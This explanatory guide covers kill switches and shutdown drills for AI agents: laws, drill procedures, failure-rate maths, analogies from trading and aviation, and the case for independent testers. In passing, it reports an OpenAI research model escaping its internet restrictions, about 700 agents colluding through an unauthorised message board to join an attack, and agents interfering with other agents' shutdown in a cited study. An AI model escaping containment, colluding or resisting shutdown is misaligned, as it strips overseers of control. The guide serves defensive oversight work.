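A pause prevents new actions but preserves the agent's memory, credentials and unfinished work, so the operator can resume it within minutes. A stop ends the processes and cancels the credentials, so restarting the agent requires a deliberate decision and some work. Undoing means repairing what the agent has already done, for instance by withdrawing a faulty fix or restoring a file from a backup. No switch can undo everything, such as an insulting email that a maintainer has already read.

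Distinguishing a pause from a shutdown helps people act sooner. Someone on duty at 3 a.m. may hesitate to shut down an agent completely, but will more readily pause it until the morning. The pause must also hold queued messages. In the earlier calculation, this would reduce the total from 300 actions to 240.

Another option is to slow the agent down. If, one minute after the alert, the harness cut the example agent's rate from 40 actions a minute to four, the agent would take about 420 actions, including the queued messages, by the end of the 30-minute decision and the final stop. That is more than with a pause but far fewer than 1,500, and the agent could continue some useful work in the meantime.

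An abrupt stop can do harm if it interrupts a task that must be completed as a whole. The example agent might have paid for a service without recording the payment, and could pay again after a restart. An agent moving customer records between databases could leave some records in both and others in neither. The harness can reduce this risk by letting the current action finish, refusing new ones, and forcing a stop after a fixed time, such as ten seconds.

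Stopping an agent does more harm when other people depend on it. In ITPro's article, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that work built around a model could halt overnight if the model became unavailable. Darren Guccione, the head of Keeper Security, expects smaller companies to suffer most because they are more likely to depend on a single model. Both companies sell security software, but the concern is reasonable. Before a pharmacy shuts off an agent that orders its medicines, it needs staff who can place the orders by hand.

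For the example agent, the choice is easier because a maintainer can wait a day for a software fix. The person on duty should pause the agent first and deal with unfinished tasks later. The stop should not erase the logs or the agent's memory, and the operator needs to save both before deleting anything, because they may be the only record of what went wrong.

### Laws and bills

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires builders of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to design them for human oversight. The people in charge must be able to detect anomalies and halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The EU has postponed this duty to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026. An agent that submits software fixes would probably not count as high-risk anyway.

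Article 93 of the act already applies, but it covers general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, it has allowed the European Commission to require a company to restrict a model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. The Next Web notes that it is not publicly known whether the Commission has used this power.

The most detailed of several proposals before the U.S. Congress is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the House on 23 July. It would have the Department of Homeland Security require certain companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from processing requests, cut off users, suspend suspicious accounts and shut the system down. The bill covers systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them.

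After a serious incident, the department could order a company to act in proportion to the danger. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order, which officials would then verify. A company could ask the department to reconsider, but would have to comply in the meantime or face a fine of up to $20 million a day. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the department would have no switch of its own, because the companies would carry out the orders.

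The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face incident, because it excludes incidents that occur during structured testing. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) points out that the break-in began in such a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, but a draft is dated 13 July, eight days before the disclosure.

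In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January 2027; otherwise its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), its prospects may improve in the next Congress, because Lieu will join the House Democratic leadership and his party will have a majority of at least 259 to 173.

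Two other bills share the name AI Emergency Button Act. John Kennedy, a Republican senator, proposed requiring anyone who sells an advanced model in the United States to build in a kill switch that the company would control. On 16 September, he tried to pass the bill quickly by asking for the Senate's unanimous consent. Rand Paul, another Republican, blocked it, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul objected that the requirement was so open-ended that it could cover search engines and medical software, and he proposed a committee to study the risks first. Tom Kean Jr, a Republican, introduced the House bill on 24 September. Neither bill appears to have advanced since.

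The Stop Rogue AI Act, which members of both parties introduced on 15 September, comes closer to what ordinary operators need. ITPro reports that the bill would have NIST develop standards and guidelines for controlling AI agents.

The example agent's operator earns far too little for the AI Kill Switch Act to apply, but the company that supplies the agent's model might be covered. A government order to that company could cut off the agent without warning in the middle of a task. The operator should know in advance what the harness does if the model becomes unavailable, including whether it switches to an untested model from another supplier.

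### The objection that no universal switch exists

Critics of these proposals doubt that anyone could switch off a dangerous AI system that runs in many places. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point tells ITPro that AI runs on phones, laptops and networks as well as in data centres, and that someone would have to find all of it before shutting it down. In IT Brew's article, Jason Rebholz, head of Evoke Security, compares a universal switch to shutting down the internet worldwide.

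The objection is strongest for models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot turn off other people's copies. As a partial answer, the Center for a New American Security, a research institute, proposed in 2024 that advanced AI chips should work only with a valid licence. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist, but that manufacturers would have to harden them against tampering and governments would have to agree to require them. The proposal would also do little about chips already in use.

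The operator of the example agent has a much smaller problem, because it owns the agent's harness, accounts and payment card and can disable them without finding every copy of the model. Other customers can keep using the model, but it can no longer write to maintainers from this agent's mailbox. Rebholz similarly advises organisations to control their own agents and defend their systems against everyone else's.

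This works only for agents that the operator knows about. Even OpenAI overlooked a version of its own model until 29 July, and a company whose employees set up agents without telling anyone may have dozens that are not on any list. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert recommends starting with an inventory and giving each agent its own identity, so that the operator can withdraw one agent's access without affecting the others.

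Expiring credentials protect against agents missing from the list. Suppose all the example agent's credentials last one hour, and only a separate program under the operator's control can renew them. If the operator stops that program, the agent loses its access within an hour, even if nobody remembers where it is running. The agent could still do harm during that hour, so expiry is a backstop for the other controls.

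## How to run a kill switch drill

In a kill switch drill, someone stops an agent in the middle of real or simulated work and measures the result. Without a drill, an operator may discover during an emergency that a control doesn't work. In September 2026, a research model that OpenAI was training got past its internet restrictions and put questions to an outside chatbot. An alert reached OpenAI's teams within 15 minutes, according to Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d’IA*. A reviewer acknowledged it, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports. A drill with a similar alert could have revealed both the faulty automatic stop and the unclear instructions.

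### Choosing the pass mark

The tester writes down the pass mark before the drill and bases it on how much harm the operator could accept. An opinion piece on military AI, Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, proposes that people must be able to interrupt a system "within the time the mission requires". This makes sense for civilian agents too. In 15 minutes at full speed, the example agent takes 600 actions. Most only read files or run tests, and with the mail service's limit, no more than ten can be new emails. The operator decides that it could apologise for ten emails, and the tester sets these pass marks:

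| Measure | What the tester counts | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping time | Minutes from the first (simulated) harmful action to the last action of any kind | 15 or less |
| Residual actions | Queued messages, payments and other actions that take effect after the agent itself has stopped working | 5 or fewer |
| Live credentials | Keys, passwords and open sessions that still work afterwards | None |
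| Restarts | Times that any part of the agent starts again within 24 hours | None |

A stopping time can look shorter than it is if timing starts late. On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a system that can cut off a research job within 35 seconds. Each job has an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room before producing output. Once someone has stopped the job, the software rejects its requests. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, which lets the software reuse a recent permission for a short time.

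CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives the instruction to stop. They would have been less than 1% of the delay in September. The job's program may also keep running without the model, so it could still carry out an action the model had already requested. According to Clubic, no independent body has published a check of OpenAI's figure.

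In July, the UK's AI Security Institute ended a set of test runs and isolated the machines within an hour of detecting unusual data transfers, according to Eurasia Review. The example agent's operator needs to act faster than that to meet the 15-minute limit.

### The procedure

The tester runs the basic drill in eight steps:

1. Copy the agent's environment, including its harness, monitor and automatic restart program. Use test mailboxes and a payment service that moves no money, with credentials that open only these test accounts.
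2. Give the agent ordinary tasks that keep all three sub-agents busy. Load its 60 queued messages so that one falls due every minute for the next hour, and leave one payment pending.
3. At a time the person on duty doesn't know, use the agent's account to email a forbidden address that belongs to the tester. Start the clock.
4. Let the person on duty respond to the alert, using only the written instructions. The builder may watch but may not help.
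5. Note when the person decides to stop the agent, when each control takes effect, and when the person believes that everything has stopped.
6. Look for later activity in the records of the mail service, the payment service and the site that hosts the test projects.
7. Try every credential from another computer, including any session that was open before the drill.
8. Watch for restarts for 24 hours, then have the person on duty restart the agent from the written instructions.

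Staff should know that a drill may take place in a given month but not exactly when, because a person who expects it will have the instructions open and the passwords ready. One manager should know the exact time, so that somebody can tell a real emergency from the drill.

Nobody should tell the agent to stop during the drill. If it obeyed, every measure might look good even though the operator hadn't tested whether cancelling its credentials works. The tester can try a spoken or typed order separately, but the drill has to test the controls on an agent that is still trying to work.

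The records in step 6 matter more than the agent's dashboard because the dashboard may cover only one part of the system. For example, if an agent has already sent a payment instruction to another system, the business has to find out whether the payment is pending, is complete or can still be stopped, according to Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*. The pending payment in step 2 tests whether the business can do this.

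Restarting a system can also cause problems. OpenAI's status page describes an outage in which a protective control had paused the system that assigns computing capacity to models. During the pause, automated programs kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the pause ended, all the changes ran at once and took several of the programs that run the models out of service. The disruption lasted about 30 minutes. No agent was involved, but the example agent could similarly flood maintainers with a day's delayed messages. Whoever restarts it should first review the queue and delete anything out of date.

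Voluntary guidance that NIST and two other US agencies published on 16 October also covers restarts. Under the guidance, organisations should confirm before a restart that their monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The guidance mainly concerns companies that train or evaluate highly capable agents.

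### A failed drill, a repair and a second drill

In the first drill of the example agent, the tester turns off the automatic pause to see what happens when a person has to do everything. The monitor raises an alert five minutes after the forbidden email. The person on duty spends most of the next 12 minutes trying to open the instructions, which are on an internal website they have no login for. A colleague eventually sends a copy.

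In minute 19, the person ends the harness program and the dashboard shows "stopped". A restart program starts the agent again 30 seconds later. While writing a report to a manager, the person notices new fixes on the test site and blocks the agent's network connection in minute 31. The agent has taken about 1,220 actions by then.

The mail service delivers the remaining 29 queued messages over the next 29 minutes, and the pending payment goes through. When the tester tries the credentials, an open mailbox session and the key for a second model supplier still work, and the instructions mentioned neither.

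The operator makes four fixes. The instructions are now on paper and on the duty phone. They start with the network block, then cover the message queue and pending payments, and they tell the person on duty to turn off automatic restarts before ending the harness program. That person also gets a separate administrator login for the mail service. The builder lists every credential and open session, with the steps for cancelling each.

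Three weeks later, the tester runs the drill again with a different forbidden action and a different person on duty. Someone who took part in the first drill might remember what to do, so a good result would be weak evidence that the instructions work. This time, the new person blocks the network in minute 10 and finishes cancelling the queue shortly after minute 12.

| Measure | Pass mark | First drill | Second drill |
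|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping time | 15 minutes | 60 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Residual actions | 5 | 30 | 2 |
| Live credentials | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Restarts | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Actions the agent took before it stopped working | No separate mark | About 1,220 | About 400 |

The improvement came from ordinary repairs to instructions and logins. The monitor still took five minutes to raise an alert. That delay is now half of the time the agent spends working after the fault, so the operator should examine it next.

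The operator should keep the failed drill in the records. With only the second result, a later reader would not know that an automatic restart had once overridden the stop, and a new builder might turn restarts back on.

### The stand-down drill

In November 2026, Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposed a "stand-down drill". An organisation tells an agent to stand down, then checks that it can no longer access any system and has stopped all activity. The article recommends that organisations, especially in national security and critical infrastructure, give agents no access to their systems until the agents pass this drill.

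It also requires testing agents as a team. Its main evidence is the Hugging Face incident, in which about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Testing one agent at a time could not have shown what the group would do. The incident is a good argument for group drills, although most operators run far fewer agents.

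Gleb Tsipursky, a behavioural scientist who runs a consultancy, describes a version for broadband companies in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless changes to a simulated network, while a supplier notification and a customer account update wait in the queue. Halfway through, the employee withdraws the agent's permission. Someone then independently checks whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials became invalid, the delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded it all.

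The credential in this drill expires at the end of a maintenance window, the period in which engineers may change the network. The employee has to cancel it before then, because otherwise it might expire on its own and make a failed stop look successful. The same problem could affect the example agent, whose credentials last an hour. Its tester should try them within minutes of the stop, while they would still work if the stop had failed.

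Neither proposal reports results from an actual drill. The case for them rests on the incidents and on the small effort a drill takes compared with the damage from a network failure. According to Tsipursky, passing the drill also justifies carefully giving the agent more to do, while anything that fails must be repaired before the agent's permissions grow.

### Harder versions

The basic drill takes place during office hours with everything else working. Once the agent passes, the tester should make one condition worse at a time, so that the cause of any failure is obvious.

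A night drill tests whether anyone responds. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, suggests asking whether someone would be paged within the hour if an incident happened on a Saturday, and when staff last replaced every credential "for real rather than on paper". For the example agent, the tester could trigger the alert at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. If the person on duty doesn't answer within five minutes, the system should page the deputy. The person who answers may be at home, using a laptop that has never connected to the agent's server, and a drill at the office would not reveal whether that laptop can connect.

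When the main contact is absent, the deputy needs both a login and the authority to use it. Oren Perez analysed 1,213 AI incidents in a September 2026 paper, summarised in Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained*, and found that about 80% had no usable stop. In four out of five of those, the missing element was legal rather than technical. These percentages are rough because incident reports often give little detail about which controls existed. Still, a deputy who can stop an agent but fears being blamed may spend 20 minutes phoning for permission. The written instructions should confirm the deputy's authority.

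For a drill with one control broken, the tester might disable the network block or the administrator's login to the mail service, so that the person on duty has to find another way to stop the agent. Another useful test is to turn off the control service itself. OpenAI designed Control Room so that if Control Room becomes unavailable, the software refuses all requests from research jobs (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). This prevents a broken switch from leaving agents running, but a fault in one service can then halt a great deal of legitimate work.

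To test many agents at once, the tester can have each of the three sub-agents start two more, for ten agents in all. The person on duty has to find and stop every one, including any that start during the shutdown. Agents may also interfere with another agent's shutdown. In a study of 17 models that Financial Express describes, this happened in 38.3% of test runs with several agents, compared with 8.4% of control runs. The study used artificial conditions, so the rates may be very different in real work.

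Where people depend on the agent, as in a pharmacy, staff should also do its work by hand for a day.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a large American share-trading firm, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a fault in the software that sent its orders to the stock market. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, described what happened in an October 2013 order.

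In the days before, Knight had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that ran this software, but a technician missed the eighth, which still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once activated this function, so orders that reached the eighth server triggered it. The function then kept sending orders to the market because the check that should have stopped it once it had bought or sold enough no longer worked.

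The system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes while handling 212 customer orders. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million a minute.

Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market open at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before trading began.

After trading started, the technology team tried to find the cause while the system was still sending orders. In one attempt to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. This made things worse, because the old function then ran on those servers too. The SEC found that Knight had no supervisory procedures to guide its staff in such an incident. Knight paid a $12 million penalty.

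A drill based on any faulty flow of orders would have shown that staff had no instructions for cutting it off, even though nobody could have written a drill for this particular fault. It might also have taught them to stop the orders before looking for the cause. They might still have hesitated, because a full stop would also have interrupted customers' legitimate orders. An operator can make that choice easier by deciding in advance how large a fault must be before the person on duty stops everything.

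### Starship's delayed break-up

On 20 April 2023, SpaceX launched its Starship rocket from Texas on its first full test flight. Several engines failed, and the rocket lost height and began to tumble over the Gulf of Mexico. Starship carried an autonomous flight safety system, a computer that sets off explosive charges to destroy the rocket if it leaves its permitted path.

SpaceX said the system issued the destruct command and all the detonators fired as expected, but the rocket broke up only after "an unexpected delay". Elon Musk, the company's head, put the delay at about 40 seconds. The explosives had opened holes in the tanks without breaking the vehicle apart, but nobody was hurt.

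The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses launches in the United States, closed its investigation in September 2023 with a list of 63 corrective actions. These included more analysis and testing of safety-critical systems, including the flight safety system. SpaceX strengthened and requalified that system before the second flight in November, when the system destroyed the rocket's upper stage after a fault.

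The April system would have passed a test that checked only whether the command went out and the detonators fired. Testers would make the same mistake with an agent if they confirmed that the operator had cancelled a password but never checked whether email had stopped arriving. The drill therefore counts messages in the test mailboxes.

The comparison has limits, because engineers can't destroy a full-size rocket every month to test the explosives and must rely largely on calculation and tests of parts. An agent's operator can rehearse the complete stop as often as they like, usually with a few hours' work.

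### What EU trading rules require

A 2017 European Commission regulation already requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a kind of kill switch. This "kill functionality", as the regulation calls it, must let a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every market where it trades. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, trading desk or client is responsible for each order.

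That second duty makes a partial stop possible. A firm that can trace orders to one faulty algorithm can cancel those orders without cancelling the rest. The example agent's operator would need similar records to stop one sub-agent and leave the other two running.

The rules also require compliance staff, who check that the firm follows the law, to always have access to the kill function or be in contact with someone who does. A companion regulation requires trading venues to be able to cancel a firm's orders when the firm is technically unable to do so. For an agent, the closest equivalent is a mail service or bank that will stop the agent's activity at the operator's request.

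Firms test their systems mainly through annual reviews. Each year, a firm has to assess and validate its trading systems, test its plans for operating in an emergency, and run its systems at twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. It must also be able to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market. The firm's risk managers write the annual report, and its internal auditors, if it has any, check it.

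The article on kill functionality sets no time limit and doesn't describe a surprise drill. It covers unexecuted orders but not completed trades. A firm could therefore comply with its wording and still lose a lot of money while staff decide whether to use the kill switch.

### How often to repeat the drill

A kill switch can break without anyone noticing, because nobody uses it in normal work. For example, an administrator's password may expire, and the operator will find out only at the next drill or emergency. Safety engineers have the same problem with emergency valves in chemical plants, which may stand open for years and then fail to close.

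Suppose hidden faults arise at a constant rate of λ a year and each drill finds and repairs every fault. Just after a drill, the chance that the switch is broken is zero. After a time t it is about λt, and just before the next drill, after an interval T, it is about λT. An emergency could come at any point in the interval, so the average chance of failure is half of the maximum:

average chance of failure ≈ λ × T / 2

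If a kill switch develops 0.1 hidden faults a year, or one every ten years, yearly drills give an average chance of failure of 0.1 × 1 / 2 = 5%. Monthly drills give 0.1 × (1/12) / 2, or about 0.4%. IEC 61508, the international standard for such safety systems, grades them partly by this number. Its lowest grade allows up to 10%, and the next allows up to 1%.

An agent's kill switch probably breaks more often than a valve, because builders and outside services keep changing the things it depends on. If the switch fails two of 12 monthly drills, two faults a year is a reasonable first estimate. The average chance of failure is then about 8% with monthly drills. With yearly drills it is 57%, using the exact formula, 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT). The simple formula gives 100% for yearly drills because it works only when λT is small.

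Drills also miss some faults. Suppose the basic monthly drill finds 80% of the faults in the first example, and only a yearly drill with harder conditions finds the rest. The average chance of failure is then 0.08 × (1/12) / 2 + 0.02 × 1 / 2, or about 1.3%, which is three times the figure for monthly drills that find everything. Most of this risk comes from faults the basic drill can't detect, so running the basic drill every week would help less than running the harder one twice a year.

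The formula assumes that faults occur at random, but a change to the agent is a known cause of faults. The operator should repeat the drill after adding a tool, a credential or a model supplier, even if the last drill was only a week ago. Governments are also starting to expect repeated checks. In September 2026, California's governor issued an executive order asking for recommendations on emergency shutdown mechanisms for the most advanced models, with ongoing independent verification, according to Financial Express. The October guidance from the three US agencies also recommends drills, as the National Law Review notes, but only as one item in a long list.

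### What a passed drill does not prove

One pass is weak statistical evidence that a kill switch is reliable. By the clean-record formula, a switch that has passed its only drill could still fail up to 95% of the time, and one that has passed all ten of its drills could still fail up to 26% of the time. The drill is more useful for finding faults than for estimating a failure rate, and a detailed record of what each control did is more useful than a pass result alone.

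The tester also chose the harmful action. A monitor can easily detect an email to a forbidden address, but a polite and false accusation against a maintainer might go unnoticed for days. The 12-minute stopping time therefore applies only to harmful actions the monitor can detect. The tester can vary the action between drills and include some that only a person would recognise as harmful.

Nor would a perfect stop undo any of the roughly 400 actions that the agent took before it in the second drill.

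Finally, the test copy may differ from the live system. An employee may have given the live agent a credential that the copy lacks, or the real mail service may take an hour to process a cancellation that the test service handles in seconds. The operator can check for such differences by stopping the live agent at a quiet hour, while it has its real credentials and a few queued messages addressed to the tester.

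## Why the tester should not be the builder

There are four reasons to have someone other than the builder run the tests and drills described so far, even though the builder could run them all and usually understands the agent best. Builders tend to repeat in their tests the assumptions they made in the design, and they lose something if a test fails. They also know steps that nobody wrote down, so they may not notice that the steps are missing, and outsiders have less reason to believe their reports. These problems need different remedies. For example, an acquaintance of the builder who has never seen the agent can expose an unwritten step, but a software maintainer has little reason to trust that acquaintance more than the builder.

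### Shared assumptions

Suppose the builder of the example agent assumes that everyone writes fault reports in English. The builder therefore gives the agent no instructions for other languages and writes no tests in them. The agent passes every test, then mishandles the first report in Portuguese.

A separate tester can catch dangers that the builder overlooked. Suppose a builder overlooks a particular danger 10% of the time when designing an agent. If a separate tester also overlooks it 10% of the time, independently of the builder, both miss it in 1% of cases. But a builder who overlooked the danger in the design will probably overlook it again when testing. If this happens 80% of the time, the danger gets through in 8% of cases.

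These figures are invented, and the 1% is optimistic because people who work separately still make some of the same mistakes. In an experiment published in 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million tests on 27 independently written versions of one program. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than chance would explain. An operator may therefore learn more from a tester with a different background, such as a former software maintainer, than from a second engineer on the builder's team.

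There is little direct evidence on how many more faults separate testers find than developers do, and it is mixed. Arthur and Nance (2000), in *Verification and Validation Without Independence*, call testing without independence "a recipe for failure", but expert opinion can't show how large the difference is. NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory tried to measure it in the 1980s by comparing two medium-sized projects that used independent testers with two similar earlier projects. The researchers concluded that the independent testers had neither helped the process nor improved the software. Four projects are too few to settle the question, and NASA's developers knew this kind of software well, but the result is a good reason not to assume that any outsider will find more faults.

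Testing is likely to be harder for outsiders because they know less about the system. A newcomer could spend days learning how the example agent's harness works and still miss a weakness that the builder could have pointed out in a minute. IEC 61508, the safety standard that covers emergency valves, gives assessors access to everyone involved and to all relevant information and equipment. A draft of the standard also requires assessors to be competent for the work (IEC, 1997). The example agent's tester could first write test cases from the agent's stated purpose, then read the builder's tests and ask the builder which parts they trust least. Reading the builder's tests first would make it easier for the tester to adopt the builder's assumptions.

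### What a failed test costs

A builder whose agent fails a test may miss a deadline, lose a payment or have to tell a manager that the work isn't finished. A builder who will also operate the agent has a reason to be careful, because the operator is responsible for later failures. But failing the test causes a certain and immediate delay, while a later failure may never happen and, if it does, may mostly harm strangers.

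The strongest evidence on testers' incentives comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. State rules required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the regulator. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants around two large cities. They randomly assigned about half the plants to a new arrangement and left the rest under the old one.

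| | Usual arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees |
| Who checked the readings | The regulator, with little scrutiny | Engineering colleges, which measured a random 20% again without warning |
| What accurate auditors earned | Nothing extra | In the second year, up to 52,500 rupees, compared with 35,000 for the least accurate |

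Under the usual arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, presumably because much lower readings would have been more likely to attract the regulator's attention. The new arrangement cut such false reports by 80%, to about 6% of audits.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the improvement remained when the researchers compared each firm's work under the two. The improvement therefore came mainly from the rules, not from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

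The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. If the plants' readings followed a bell curve, that would move a typical plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties, cut pollution the most. Duflo and colleagues measured this in a separate survey about six months after the last audits, so the result does not depend on the auditors' honesty.

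Under the old arrangement, the auditors were already outsiders. The rules barred a firm from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. These safeguards did not work well while plants could choose a lenient auditor and withhold payment for a bad report. Similarly, an operator who can replace an outside tester after an unfavourable result gains little from hiring one.

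Outside testers can also become dependent on an industry. Duflo and colleagues cite a study comparing a credit rating agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. To avoid this dependence, operators should consider who chooses the tester, who pays and who checks the results.

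The Gujarat experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support each other. For example, rechecking alone gives auditors only a weak incentive to report accurately if a reputation for leniency still brings them customers. They also caution that the results may not apply elsewhere. The experiment compared outside auditors under different incentives, not builders with outsiders, so the 29% doesn't estimate how often builders misreport. But a builder often has at least as much to lose from a bad result as a hired auditor does.

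The new arrangement cost almost twice as much per audit, and much of the extra money paid for the work itself. The researchers estimated that a full audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors charged less because they skipped measurements.

An operator can save time by having an independent tester recheck only a random sample of the builder's test runs. Rechecking all 299 runs would take about 50 hours, while rechecking 60 would take ten. If the builder recorded five failures as passes, a sample of 60 has about a 68% chance of including at least one. Because the builder can't know in advance which runs the tester will choose, the builder has a reason to record all of them honestly.

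### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*). In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down, and the crew could not counter it effectively.

Boeing did part of the safety certification itself. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, allows some of a manufacturer's employees to check designs on its behalf, as AirInsight explains. These employees know the aircraft well, but they work for the company whose designs they check.

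According to Business Jet Traveler, a Boeing employee raised concerns inside the company in 2016 about repeated MCAS activation but did not report them to the regulator, the FAA. Boeing did not change the design enough to resolve the concerns.

Boeing also assumed that pilots would react to this kind of fault within four seconds. One of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and called the situation "catastrophic", according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. Boeing did not share this result with the FAA or the airlines' pilots. An independent tester who received all the results might have questioned the assumption.

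In February 2021, the Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the OIG, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that the certification system did not ensure that Boeing's representatives were independent enough. Similarly, an operator could have a complete launch checklist for an agent and still not know that the evidence left out the most worrying test.

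A manufacturer may also influence tests that outsiders carry out. The Senate Commerce Committee investigated a simulator test held after the crashes, when the FAA was deciding whether the 737 MAX could fly again. It concluded that Boeing officials had improperly coached the pilots by reminding them, just before the test, which switch to use. One FAA pilot reacted in about four seconds, and another took about 16. The committee based its findings on whistleblowers and an interview with one FAA employee who supported their account. Government lawyers prevented a second employee from answering questions about the test. If the account is right, the results gave little support to the four-second assumption, even though the pilots had been prompted.

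The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) also blames mistaken engineering assumptions, secrecy among Boeing's managers and poor FAA oversight, so the case does not prove that delegation caused the crashes. The FAA had a practical reason to rely on Boeing. Its office overseeing the company had only 47 employees, according to World of Aviation, and testing every part itself would have required many more. A regulator or an AI agent's operator can use the maker's tests for most of the evidence, but someone independent should examine the most dangerous assumptions.

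### Steps nobody wrote down

When builders run a kill switch drill, they show that the controls work, but not that anyone else could use them. If the instructions read "cancel the mail key" but leave out where to do it, a builder who does this every week won't notice the gap. In the example agent's first drill, the person on duty lost most of 12 minutes because the instructions were on a website that required a login. The builder would already have been logged in, so the problem would not have come up.

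People find it hard to imagine not knowing what they know. In a 1990 experiment at Stanford University, Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap the rhythm of well-known songs and predict how often listeners would name the tune. The tappers predicted about half the time, but listeners identified only three of 120 songs. Writing emergency instructions is a different task, but a builder who can picture every screen may likewise overestimate how clear a short note will be to someone else.

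A tester's lack of knowledge is useful in a drill for stopping the agent, because the tester should know about as much as whoever might have to stop it when the builder is unreachable or has left the company. The drill doesn't require a specialist or a formal report. Lack of knowledge is a disadvantage in tests of the agent's behaviour, where an inexperienced tester may miss faults that the builder would recognise.

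### Why outsiders might doubt a pass

A maintainer deciding whether to allow the example agent into a software project usually has to rely on someone else's account of the tests. The maintainer has more reason to trust a reported pass if the tester would also have reported a failure.

Suppose 30% of new agents have a serious fault, and testing finds 80% of these faults without ever failing a sound agent. After an honest pass, the chance that the agent still has a fault is:

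(0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70) ≈ 8%

Now suppose that the tester reports a pass in half of the cases where testing found a fault. A faulty agent then has a 60% chance of a reported pass, and the result is:

(0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70) ≈ 20%

A maintainer reading a builder's own test report can't tell whether the builder was honest, and may reasonably distrust the report either way. An honest builder can therefore benefit from an independent test even if it finds no new faults. The maintainer still needs to know who chose and paid the tester and whether the tester could publish a bad result, because "independently tested" doesn't specify any of this.

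This argument matters less when few outsiders depend on the test result, as with an agent that only sorts its owner's notes. Believing the result also helps outsiders decide whether to deal with an agent, but doesn't make the agent safer. If they wrongly think the tester was independent, they could trust the agent too much.

### Technical, managerial and financial independence

The National Academies, which advise the US government, describe independence as a test team's freedom to work "without interference or restraint". Engineers commonly distinguish three kinds. IEEE (2004), a professional engineering association, covers them in its standard 1012 on checking software. For the example agent, they could work like this:

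| Kind | Meaning | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | The tester did not help build the system and forms a separate view of the problem | The tester writes new cases before reading the builder's |
| Managerial | The tester chooses what to test and how, and reports without needing the builder's approval | The person in charge of the agent gets the results at the same time as the builder |
| Financial | Someone outside the development team controls the testing budget | The builder cannot cut the tester's hours or withhold payment after a failure |

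A tester may have one kind of independence without the others. The auditors in Gujarat had not designed the factories they audited, but they depended on them for money. Boeing's representatives acted for the FAA but were paid by Boeing. A colleague testing the example agent might have no technical connection to it but report to the builder's manager, who might have promised a launch date.

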